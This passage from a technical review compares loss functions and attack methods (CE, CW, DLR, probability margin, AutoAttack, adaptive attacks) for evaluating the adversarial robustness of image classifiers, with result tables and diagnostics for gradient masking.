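| 91.1% | 31.89% | 31.63% | 33.91% | 33.97% |
| 92.2% | 30.45% | 30.23% | 33.03% | 33.06% |

The two groups appear to have used the same three networks, since the architectures and training papers match and the CE results differ by less than 0.1 points. The extra steps can't explain the last column either, because they barely improved the CE results.

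Maximising CE, CW and DLR together was slightly worse than maximising CE alone on all three networks, and on the one ImageNet network in the same experiment. Using three copies brought the attack roughly level with CE. It is unclear why the combination did worse. While the classifier is still correct, CW is usually the lowest of the three losses and should receive the most weight, yet the results stayed close to those of CE.

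The "searched" losses come from earlier projects in which a program tried many formulas. One of them rewards the attack for lowering the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to. Guo and colleagues conclude that choosing losses that work well together makes a stronger attack. The searched losses were also stronger individually. On all 17 networks in the study, the best of eight separate APGD attacks used one of the four searched losses. But the alternating attack did as well as the three searched losses on these networks. CE, CW and DLR were therefore strong and different enough to be useful, and how the losses were combined mattered at least as much as which ones were chosen.

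Guo and colleagues also examined which losses each attacked copy raised. They counted a copy as contributing to a loss if its rescaled value for that loss was at least three quarters of the highest among the copies. By this measure, 61.3% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet contributed to all eight losses. They infer that the losses seldom conflict, which would explain why one copy does almost as well as eight.

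This agreement may not hold for the images on which the attacks' results differ. The gap between CE and the best attacks in the table is two to three points, so the comparison depends on a few hundred images out of 10,000.

### Two kinds of cross-entropy in one formula

Xie and colleagues combine two losses without weights, stages or copies. Their probability margin, p_r − p_y, mixes ordinary CE with targeted CE, log p_r, in proportions that change with the probabilities. The loss is GAMA-PGD's objective without the distance term, although they present it as new.

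The result lies between CE and CW. Let D = p_y − p_r be the true class's lead in probability. Compared with the weight on the runner-up, the weight on any other wrong class is

$$\frac{D}{1 + D}$$

times what it would be under CE. This factor is at most one half and falls to zero at the decision boundary. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, with the first class true, CE gives the third class 67% as much weight as the runner-up and the probability margin gives it 30%. For 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, CE still gives it 67%, but the probability margin gives it only 11%.

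With ordinary PGD, the probability margin loss beat CE, CW and DLR on all 29 networks. It usually led the best of the three by 0.1 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by more than one point on most of the ImageNet networks. But the alternating attack was stronger than the probability margin on 28 of the 29, by 0.38 to 0.73 points. Narrowing the focus within a single loss therefore gained less than starting with CE, perhaps because the probability margin is never as broad as CE.

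The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) adds a first stage of 25 steps and beats the alternating attack on all 29 networks. Under the published algorithm's run numbering, a single run starts by maximising −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times that of CE, so PGD takes the same steps with either loss. PMA is therefore another attack that, in effect, starts with CE and finishes with a margin loss. Varying the first stage from 15 to 35 steps changed the results on three CIFAR-10 networks by less than 0.1 points.

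PMA typically beat the alternating attack by 0.15 points. Much of this lead may be due to PMA's step sizes, which start near 2ε in each stage. Margin decomposition uses the same step-size schedule as PMA, and it beat the alternating attack on 18 of these 29 networks. It had lost to the alternating attack on 13 of 15 networks in the earlier study, where those two attacks used the same schedule, so step sizes may also explain this change.

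### Many attacks on one network

Several of these studies test the same CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, so all the methods can be roughly compared. Most of the figures below come from Xie and colleagues, those for the two hybrids and targeted APGD from Al-Najjar and Jelasity, and those for the eight simultaneous losses from Guo and colleagues. The constraint relaxation attack comes from *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, by Pan, Wu and colleagues.

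| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CE alone | 70.31% |
| DLR alone | 68.31% |
| CW alone | 68.22% |
| Probability margin alone | 68.10% |
| Eight losses at once, one copy | 67.75% |
| One CE gradient, then DLR (Variant A) | 67.67% |
| MIFPE alone | 67.51% |
| Eight losses at once, five copies | 67.51% |
| Alternating losses | 67.46% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% |
| Margin decomposition | 67.42% |
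| PMA | 67.33% |
| AutoAttack | 67.31% |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.21% |
| Union of 17 attacks | 67.20% |

Using only CE would overestimate this network's robustness by at least three points, and using only CW would overestimate it by at least one. The methods from MIFPE downwards differ by at most about 0.3 points, or 31 of the 10,000 test images. Differences between studies in random starts and step sizes could change the order of some of these rows.

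Constraint relaxation uses only a targeted margin loss instead of mixing losses. It targets a few wrong classes, and for the first 10 of every 30 steps it lets the change to the image slightly exceed the budget. It counts a success only after cutting the change back to the permitted size. Pan and colleagues report lower network accuracy under this attack than under AutoAttack on 95 of 105 networks, with about one sixteenth of the backward passes. Removing the relaxation raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 points on six leading networks, so briefly enlarging the search region can also help an attack move on from points where it would otherwise get stuck.

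A different search can find adversarial examples that more random starts miss. On another network, constraint relaxation succeeded on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed every time on ten of them.

A second loss can help much more when a network's outputs are saturated. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that APGD with CE could not bring one such network, a transformer, to 0% accuracy, even with a budget of 255/255 and extensive tuning. The study used the CW margin instead.

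Xie and colleagues measured how much a single good attack misses by adding 16 other attacks to PMA on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of them, all 16 together lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 percentage points more than PMA alone. When they added one attack to PMA, a targeted one usually helped most, and ordinary PGD with CE never gained more than 0.03 points. Trying other target classes was therefore more useful than adding another untargeted loss.

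On the tenth network, which combines the outputs of two classifiers, the full union lowered accuracy by 1.36 points. Adding PGD with CE to PMA lowered it by 0.01 points, adding PGD with DLR by 0.39, and adding targeted DLR by 0.52.

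## What a disagreement between the losses shows about a defence

PGD attacks using the CE, CW and DLR losses give robust accuracies within a few percentage points of each other on most leading networks, but differ by as much as 85 points on some other defences. A gap that large is evidence about the defence as well as the attack, though it may be weaker evidence than it seems.

The table gives results for six CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein attacked with each loss in turn. They used PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, for 100 iterations from each of five random starts. The budget ε was 0.031 for the neural level sets network and 8/255 for the others. The last column gives the robust accuracy that each network's developers had published, in some cases for only part of the test set.

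| Training method | CE | CW | DLR | AutoAttack | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.48% | 66.67% | 56.61% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.90% | 1.29% | 5.38% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| MMA | 50.41% | 51.29% | 51.39% | 41.44% | 47.18% |
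| Standard adversarial training | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

### Matching the patterns to causes

Pang and colleagues published Max-Mahalanobis training in 2020. The network converts an image into a feature vector, and each class has a fixed target vector. Each logit is minus the distance to that class's target, so the classifier chooses the class with the nearest target. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. In single precision, a difference of 200 makes the whole CE gradient round to zero. CW and DLR avoid this problem because they contain no exponentials, so numerical saturation is the obvious explanation for the 85-point gap.

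That explanation is an inference, and one experiment supports it only in part. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, accuracy fell from 24% to 18%. If saturation had been the only obstacle, accuracy should have fallen much further. The initial 24% is also far below the 85.72% that Croce and Hein measured with CE, so the two groups' attacks or networks must have differed.

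The logits of the wrong classes may explain why the division did not help more. They are all close to −200, so even after rescaling, CE pulls the image towards nine targets at once. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by choosing one wrong class at a time and moving the image's features towards that class's target, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. They left as an exercise the question of whether PGD with the logit margin could do the same, and Croce and Hein's CW result suggests that it can.

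**Neural level sets.** The evidence for saturation is much stronger here, because dividing this network's logits was enough to make a CE attack work. Croce and Hein also ran CE with six versions of PGD and with APGD, using first steps from ε/10 to 2ε, and all seven attacks left exactly 78.94% accuracy. Attacks that moved the images would be unlikely to agree so precisely. More likely, the images stayed at their random starting points, a few of which the network already misclassified.

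Saturation cannot explain why the same network's accuracy was ten points higher under DLR than under CW. Step size accounts for some of that gap, which was only about four points with steps of 2ε (44.45% under DLR and 40.56% under CW). With the smaller steps, CW fooled the network on one more image than the full AutoAttack ensemble, which does not include the CW loss.

**Adversarial interpolation.** None of the three losses comes within 20 points of AutoAttack's figure. Longer steps help all of them. Plain PGD with steps of 2ε left accuracy at 62.52% with CE, 57.87% with CW and 46.72% with DLR. A longer step cannot move a pixel value whose computed gradient is zero, so the gradients must be usable but misleading. This fits the diagnosis in *Imbalanced Gradients* that label smoothing weakens the gradients of the wrong classes.

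Chan and colleagues used Jacobian regularisation to make a network's gradients with respect to the pixels resemble natural images. CE and CW break almost every image, so there is little masking. DLR does slightly worse at this step size, but with APGD it also leaves accuracy below 2%. The two parts of AutoAttack that don't maximise any of the three losses were much weaker. FAB left accuracy at 58.13% and Square Attack at 71.43%. A network with no real robustness can therefore look robust to a gradient-free attack, even when its gradients are useful to other attacks.

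*Imbalanced Gradients* suggests that this kind of regularisation suppresses the gradients of the wrong classes. However, it tested only a version of the defence with added one-step adversarial training. That version's accuracy was 19.36% under ordinary PGD and 17.32% under margin decomposition, a gap too small to show much about the original defence.

### What a large gap proves

If CE leaves 85.72% accuracy and CW leaves 0.53% on the same images and within the same budget, the CE figure overstates the network's robustness by at least 85.19 percentage points, regardless of why CE missed the adversarial examples that CW found.

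This argument, as stated, requires a deterministic classifier. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomised classifier that misclassified unaltered images of handwritten digits 5–10% of the time. An attacker could "break" it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake. A gap between two attacks on such a classifier may depend partly on how many attempts each attack had.

Inferring from the gap that the defence masks its gradients is harder. CW is also a gradient attack, and it succeeds almost every time on the Max-Mahalanobis network, so the gradients of the logits contain the information an attacker needs. The masking there affects CE, not gradient attacks in general. CE can also fail on a simple linear classifier in exact arithmetic, because it pulls the image towards several classes at once. The gap alone is therefore not enough to tell whether CE failed for that reason or because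 of rounding.

A gap between the losses also doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide the gradients, or even that the developers were misled. For the neural level sets network, the developers reported 43.17% robust accuracy, only three points above AutoAttack's figure. The figure of almost 79% came from Croce and Hein's own CE attacks, which they used to show how that loss fails. For the adversarial interpolation network, however, the published 68.7% was 32 points too high.

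The lowest figure may also be far above the true robust accuracy. An evaluator who ran the three losses on the adversarial interpolation network would discard CE's 71.48% and CW's 66.67% and report DLR's 56.61%, but the real value is at most 36.45%. The evaluator couldn't tell from the three figures how much lower a better attack would bring the accuracy.

It would also be a mistake to assume that CE usually fails and DLR corrects it. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with each loss on 100 test images per defence. The table below shows three of the several defences they tested, and the last column gives the accuracy after they had repaired the developers' original attack.

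| Defence | CE | DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The last two defences try to detect and reject adversarial images. The attack with DLR could not get past the rejection mechanism in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. DLR was designed to avoid CE's scaling problem, but Pintor and colleagues found that its own scaling made it fail on deep neural rejection. DLR divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. The defence's classifier gives almost equal scores to images unlike its training data, so this gap becomes extremely small.

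### Why agreement is weaker evidence

An evaluator could easily mistake agreement between the losses for confirmation that their accuracy figures are right. In the first table, the MMA network keeps between 50.41% and 51.39% accuracy under all three losses. AutoAttack lowers this to 41.44%. The losses agree almost as closely on the network with standard adversarial training, but there AutoAttack's figure is less than one point below the CE figure. The losses therefore overestimate robust accuracy by about eight points more on the MMA network.

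Agreement between the three attacks is not strong evidence that a defence is robust, because the attacks do not fail independently. All three losses combine the same logit gradients, and no choice of loss can make up for uninformative gradients, as was the case with the k-winners-take-all network. The untargeted losses can also all direct the attack towards the wrong rival class.

Targeted attacks find many errors on the MMA network that untargeted attacks miss. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with untargeted DLR reduced accuracy to 50.26%, while nine targeted runs reduced it to 41.74%. On the adversarial interpolation network, the same change lowered accuracy from 49.40% to 37.54%. The targeted attacks used more iterations in total, but extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because results on the MMA network barely changed when Croce and Hein varied the untargeted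 attack's loss or step size.

Two losses can also agree because neither deals with randomness in the defence. On a defence that applies random changes to each image before classifying it, Pintor and colleagues measured 12% accuracy with CE and 12% with DLR. After they averaged the gradient over random points and repaired other faults in the original attack, accuracy fell to 0%.

When the losses agree on a very low robust accuracy, either result alone is enough to show that the defence fails. On the Jacobian-regularised network, for example, CE and CW each break more than 98% of the images.

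### A disputed case: geometry-aware training

Most defences produce gaps smaller than 85 points. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) presents a method whose results vary less with the attack loss. The method is based on the idea that a network has limited capacity and should use more of it on training images near the decision boundary, which are easier to attack. During training, it counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify each image, and it gives images that need fewer steps more weight in the training loss.

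Antoniou and colleagues tested the RobustBench version, which was also trained on extra images with automatically assigned labels. Their collection includes another network with the same architecture that was trained on extra unlabelled images without this reweighting.

| Network | CE | CW | DLR | CE, CW, DLR in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-aware | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.69% |
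| Extra unlabelled data | 62.09% | 60.86% | 61.16% | 59.97% |

The geometry-aware network appears 4.6 points more robust than the other with CE, but slightly less robust with any of the other attacks. The two networks may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reweighting, but it shows that using CE alone could have changed which method looked better.

The lower figures for the geometry-aware network have held up well. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports 59.64% with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031, and 59.56% with a search over many attacks. CE had overestimated the network's robustness by about seven points, but most of that robustness remained.

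Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) got less favourable results in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, where they used the method to retrain a network on CIFAR-10 alone, without extra data. They attacked the network with CE after multiplying its logits by 10, and did the same to networks from two other methods. One of these, friendly adversarial training, uses less extreme adversarial images than standard adversarial training. The table compares their results with the figures each method's developers reported for 20 ordinary PGD steps.

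| Training method | Published, ordinary CE | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| Geometry-aware training | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The multiplication made the attack weaker on the first two networks and ten points stronger on the geometry-aware one. A longer attack, with five runs of 40 steps, reduced accuracy on the geometry-aware network to 43.27%. The published figure for standard adversarial training under that attack is 46.08%, so geometry-aware training may have made the network less robust. Some of the difference could come from retraining, because the two columns do not always describe the same network.

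Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to larger logits restoring gradients that had vanished. They cite Croce and Hein's experiment with the neural level sets network, but that experiment divided the logits. If a network were already too confident, multiplying its logits by 10 would make saturation worse.

A better explanation is the opposite problem, that CE spreads its gradient across wrong classes with similar logits. Two wrong classes whose logits differ by 0.2 get weights in a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the ratio to 7.4 to 1, so the attack concentrates on the class with the higher logit, much as CW does. This would also explain why CW beat CE by six points on the RobustBench version. Hitaj and colleagues did not run CW, DLR or AutoAttack on their network, so they could not test this explanation.

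The evidence for staged attacks comes from Antoniou and colleagues, who tested only RobustBench models. None of the first four networks in this section's opening table was among them. Where the CE gradient is exactly zero, a first stage with CE would leave the image at its starting point, so the attack would amount to a shorter run with the remaining losses. That might still break the Max-Mahalanobis network, where CW works well. On the adversarial interpolation network, where CE, CW and DLR all perform poorly, nobody has shown that running them in stages would help.

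### Further checks and their false alarms

#### An unlimited budget

If the attacker can change the image without limit, true robust accuracy is zero, as in the ballot study. Even a budget of 0.5 allows a useful check, because the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey and make all images identical. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten classes of equal size.

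Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of check on an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, whose developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The steep fall towards that figure showed that the developers' attack was failing, though they had taken it as evidence of real robustness. To compute CE, the code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, softmax and then another logarithm to each network's output, which is very unstable numerically.

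Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replacing CE with a margin loss lowered accuracy to less than 20% at a budget of 0.031, compared with the 57% the developers had reported. Nine targeted attacks, each with five random starts, then brought it below 5%.

An unlimited attack can also fail on a sound defence. Pintor and colleagues tried APGD without a budget on ten images for each of six published robust models, and it failed on at least two images for every model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For one of these models, trained with extra unlabelled data, APGD with CE failed on four images, but Yao and colleagues' search lowered the model's robust accuracy only from AutoAttack's 59.53% to 59.51%. APGD failed on just two images for the MMA network, where untargeted losses overstate robustness far more. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to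 how much an evaluation overstates robustness.

One possible reason is APGD's long first step. Without a limit, it can send pixel values straight to 0 or 1, where the gradient may be much less useful than near the original image. An attack can fail without a limit and still work well at 8/255. Passing the check is also inconclusive, since unlimited attacks succeeded on the networks with the most imbalanced gradients.

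#### Attacks without gradients

If an attack that uses only the classifier's scores finds more adversarial examples than a gradient attack, the gradient attack must have missed some. RobustBench now flags a result as potentially flawed when the score-based Square Attack reduces accuracy further than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack do.

The flag does not measure how serious the problem is. In Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack matched or beat every gradient attack on each of nine networks for handwritten digits. One of these networks has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, so that attack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.56 points.

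Comparing Square Attack with each loss separately gives more information. On the Max-Mahalanobis network, Square Attack left 35.82% robust accuracy, against 89.48% for a single APGD run with CE. The gap shows that CE failed, though 35.82% is itself much too high. On the adversarial interpolation network, Square Attack left 66.88%, which is lower than the 71.40% from one run of CE but much higher than the 49.40% from untargeted DLR. The comparison would therefore reveal CE's error but miss DLR's.

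#### Rescaled logits and higher precision

An evaluator who suspects that CE is weakening the attack can try dividing the logits by several constants and multiplying them by several others. Division exposes saturation, and multiplication can expose a gradient spread over too many classes. Keeping the original scale among the trials is important because a factor that strengthens the attack on one network can weaken it on another, as Hitaj and colleagues' results for standard adversarial training show.

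Rescaling changes both the rounding and the direction of the CE gradient, so rescaling alone cannot show which one causes the CE attack to fail. Repeating the attack in double precision would change only the rounding. The Max-Mahalanobis network has logit gaps near 200, which are well within the range of double precision. If its accuracy under the CE attack were still high in double precision, the cause would be the gradient's direction.

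#### Six indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues designed automatic tests that inspect the attack as it runs and check for six common faults. They test for unavailable gradients, unstable predictions and unconstrained failure on a small sample of images, and for the other three faults on the full set.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the program returns an error | replace the faulty component when computing gradients |
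| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more on average within an l2 distance of 0.001 | average over random points |
| Silent success | an earlier image fooled the classifier but the final one does not | keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | use more steps or another step size |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the defence | attack the whole defence |
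| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails with no budget | change the loss |

Silent success is a simple programming fault, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries. It can also create a false disagreement between losses if one attack passes through an adversarial example while the other happens to stop on one.

The indicators worked well on the three defences in the earlier comparison. On the distilled network, CE had unavailable gradients and failed even with no limit on the perturbation, while DLR triggered no indicator. On the two defences that reject images, DLR instead failed on some images even with no limit. The indicators also detected unstable predictions on the defence with random image changes, where CE and DLR had both given 12%. Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may still exist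 when no indicator is triggered, because the tests detect only known faults.

### Attacks built for one defence

All the standard losses may also be unsuitable for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask developers to try an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues later examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks.

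The best loss sometimes did not use the final logits. One defence combined several generative networks, which learn what images of each class look like, with a detector for unusual predictions. On CIFAR-10, the defence took its input from a layer inside an ordinary image network. Tramèr and colleagues chose an image from another class and altered the original until its values at that layer matched. The rest of the defence then received nearly the same input as it would have from the other image, so the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. Comparing CE with CW on the final output would not have suggested this attack.

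Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences and that evaluators cannot automate adaptive attacks. Yao and colleagues tried to automate part of the work. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches through combinations of techniques that experts have used before:

1. It tries removing layers from the network or replacing their gradients with approximations, and keeps the version on which APGD with CE works best.
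2. It tries different attacks, settings and losses on 100 images. The losses can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits or probabilities.
3. It repeatedly discards the weakest three quarters of the candidates and doubles the number of images, until one attack remains.
4. It repeats the search on the images that have survived, and normally builds a sequence of three attacks.

Across 24 defences, the search found significantly stronger attacks than AutoAttack on ten, lowering accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest gain was on a defence with a detector, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 77.64%. Three attacks from the search reduced this to 39.54%, and eight reduced it to 26.87%. An attack designed by the defence's developers, combined with gradient-free attacks, had reduced it to 31.6%.

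On five leading RobustBench models, the search changed AutoAttack's result by less than 0.1 points. These models use improved forms of adversarial training and have no unusual components for the search to remove or bypass. The small change gives some support to AutoAttack's figures for such models, although every attack the search found for them was a variation of APGD.

The search chose CE less often than DLR or a margin-based hinge loss, and Yao and colleagues question the habit of using CE as the default. Removing the choice of loss lowered the search's score by 3% on average across one group of defences. On one network, though, most of a ten-point improvement came when the tool removed a single layer that distorted the output scores, a more direct remedy than trying more losses on the unmodified network.

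The tool's first step scores changes to the network by how well CE works, so on a saturated network it could select a poor change before trying any other loss. The tool also did slightly worse than AutoAttack on a network trained with feature scattering, leaving 37.11% robust accuracy where AutoAttack left 36.74%.

Human experts still had an advantage on some defences. On *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the automated search reduced accuracy to 3.07%, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced it to 0%. Yao and colleagues accept that their tool can only recombine known techniques and that experts will have to invent new ones. They therefore claim less than full automation, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' results.

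In 2022, Antoniou and colleagues described the usual procedure as an AutoAttack evaluation, which developers can follow with adaptive attacks on possible weaknesses of their own model. Some researchers still use a similar set of standard attacks, as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* did in 2026. Such a set can give a good estimate of robustness for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Adaptive attacks matter more for a defence with a detector, a random component or an unusual output layer, because attacks using the standard losses may all target the wrong part of the system.
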